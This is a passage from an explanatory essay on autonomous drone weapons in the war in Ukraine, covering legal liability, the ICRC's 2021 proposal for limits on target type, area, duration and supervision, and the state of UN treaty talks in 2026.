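The evidence on the cost of wasted weapons consists of calculations and a little testimony. Poor recognition wastes munitions on objects that resemble targets, and the ten drones near Bakhmut apparently struck about three targets. The pressure to avoid this waste weakens as drones become cheaper.

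Legal liability, unlike the other two, has produced written rules, such as the Ukrainian prohibition and the American system of senior reviews. There is much less evidence that fear of punishment affects how a crew chooses a search area. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is uncertain whether anyone could hold the commander responsible for an unlawful strike, and uncertain liability deters less. Hoskins expects countries to set the law aside in a war for survival: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

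He may be right about desperate states, but the United States, which is not desperate, appears to have been more cautious. Just Security found no reports that it uses offensive weapons that choose their own targets, though the Pentagon has not said that it doesn't. American officials could be cautious because they have not needed these weapons urgently. In Ukraine and Russia, the pressures to widen the limits therefore look stronger than the pressures to keep them, at least where jamming is heavy and few civilians remain. The balance should be different in a city, but the attack in Zaporizhzhia suggests that it sometimes isn't.

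### The ICRC proposal and the UN talks

In 2021 the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, and those that target people. It would allow others if they were used only against targets such as objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians are present, and within limits on duration, area and scale, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off. It did not specify these limits in minutes or kilometres. A Harpy sent against radars at sea would meet the condition on targets but not the one on supervision, while the drones near Bakhmut would fall under the ban. The proposal would not cover a Switchblade whose operator picks each target, because it is not an autonomous weapon.

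Armed forces object that supervision fails under jamming, which is when they most want autonomy. This is a serious objection to a universal supervision rule, since an unsupervised Harpy over empty water may endanger fewer civilians than a supervised drone over a town. It has less force against limits on area and time, because a crew can set them before launch and they don't depend on a link. The American directive already expects commanders to have such limits in mind, though American officials prefer a standard that varies with the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also records the argument that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do. Competition would give a state a reason to want the option, but it doesn't explain why the weapon would need an unlimited search area.

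The UN talks have not turned any of this into binding law. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the conventional weapons convention in 2013 and created a group of governmental experts in 2016. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* later set 2026 as the target for a treaty. Just Security reported in July 2026 that disagreement over definitions was among the main obstacles. The following month, UNITED24 Media reported that governments were still negotiating and had agreed no binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the outlet that there was "a need, clearly, for clarity". The experts were due to report to the convention's review conference before the end of the year. Even a favourable report could only have led to the drafting of a treaty, which governments would then have had to ratify before it bound their crews.
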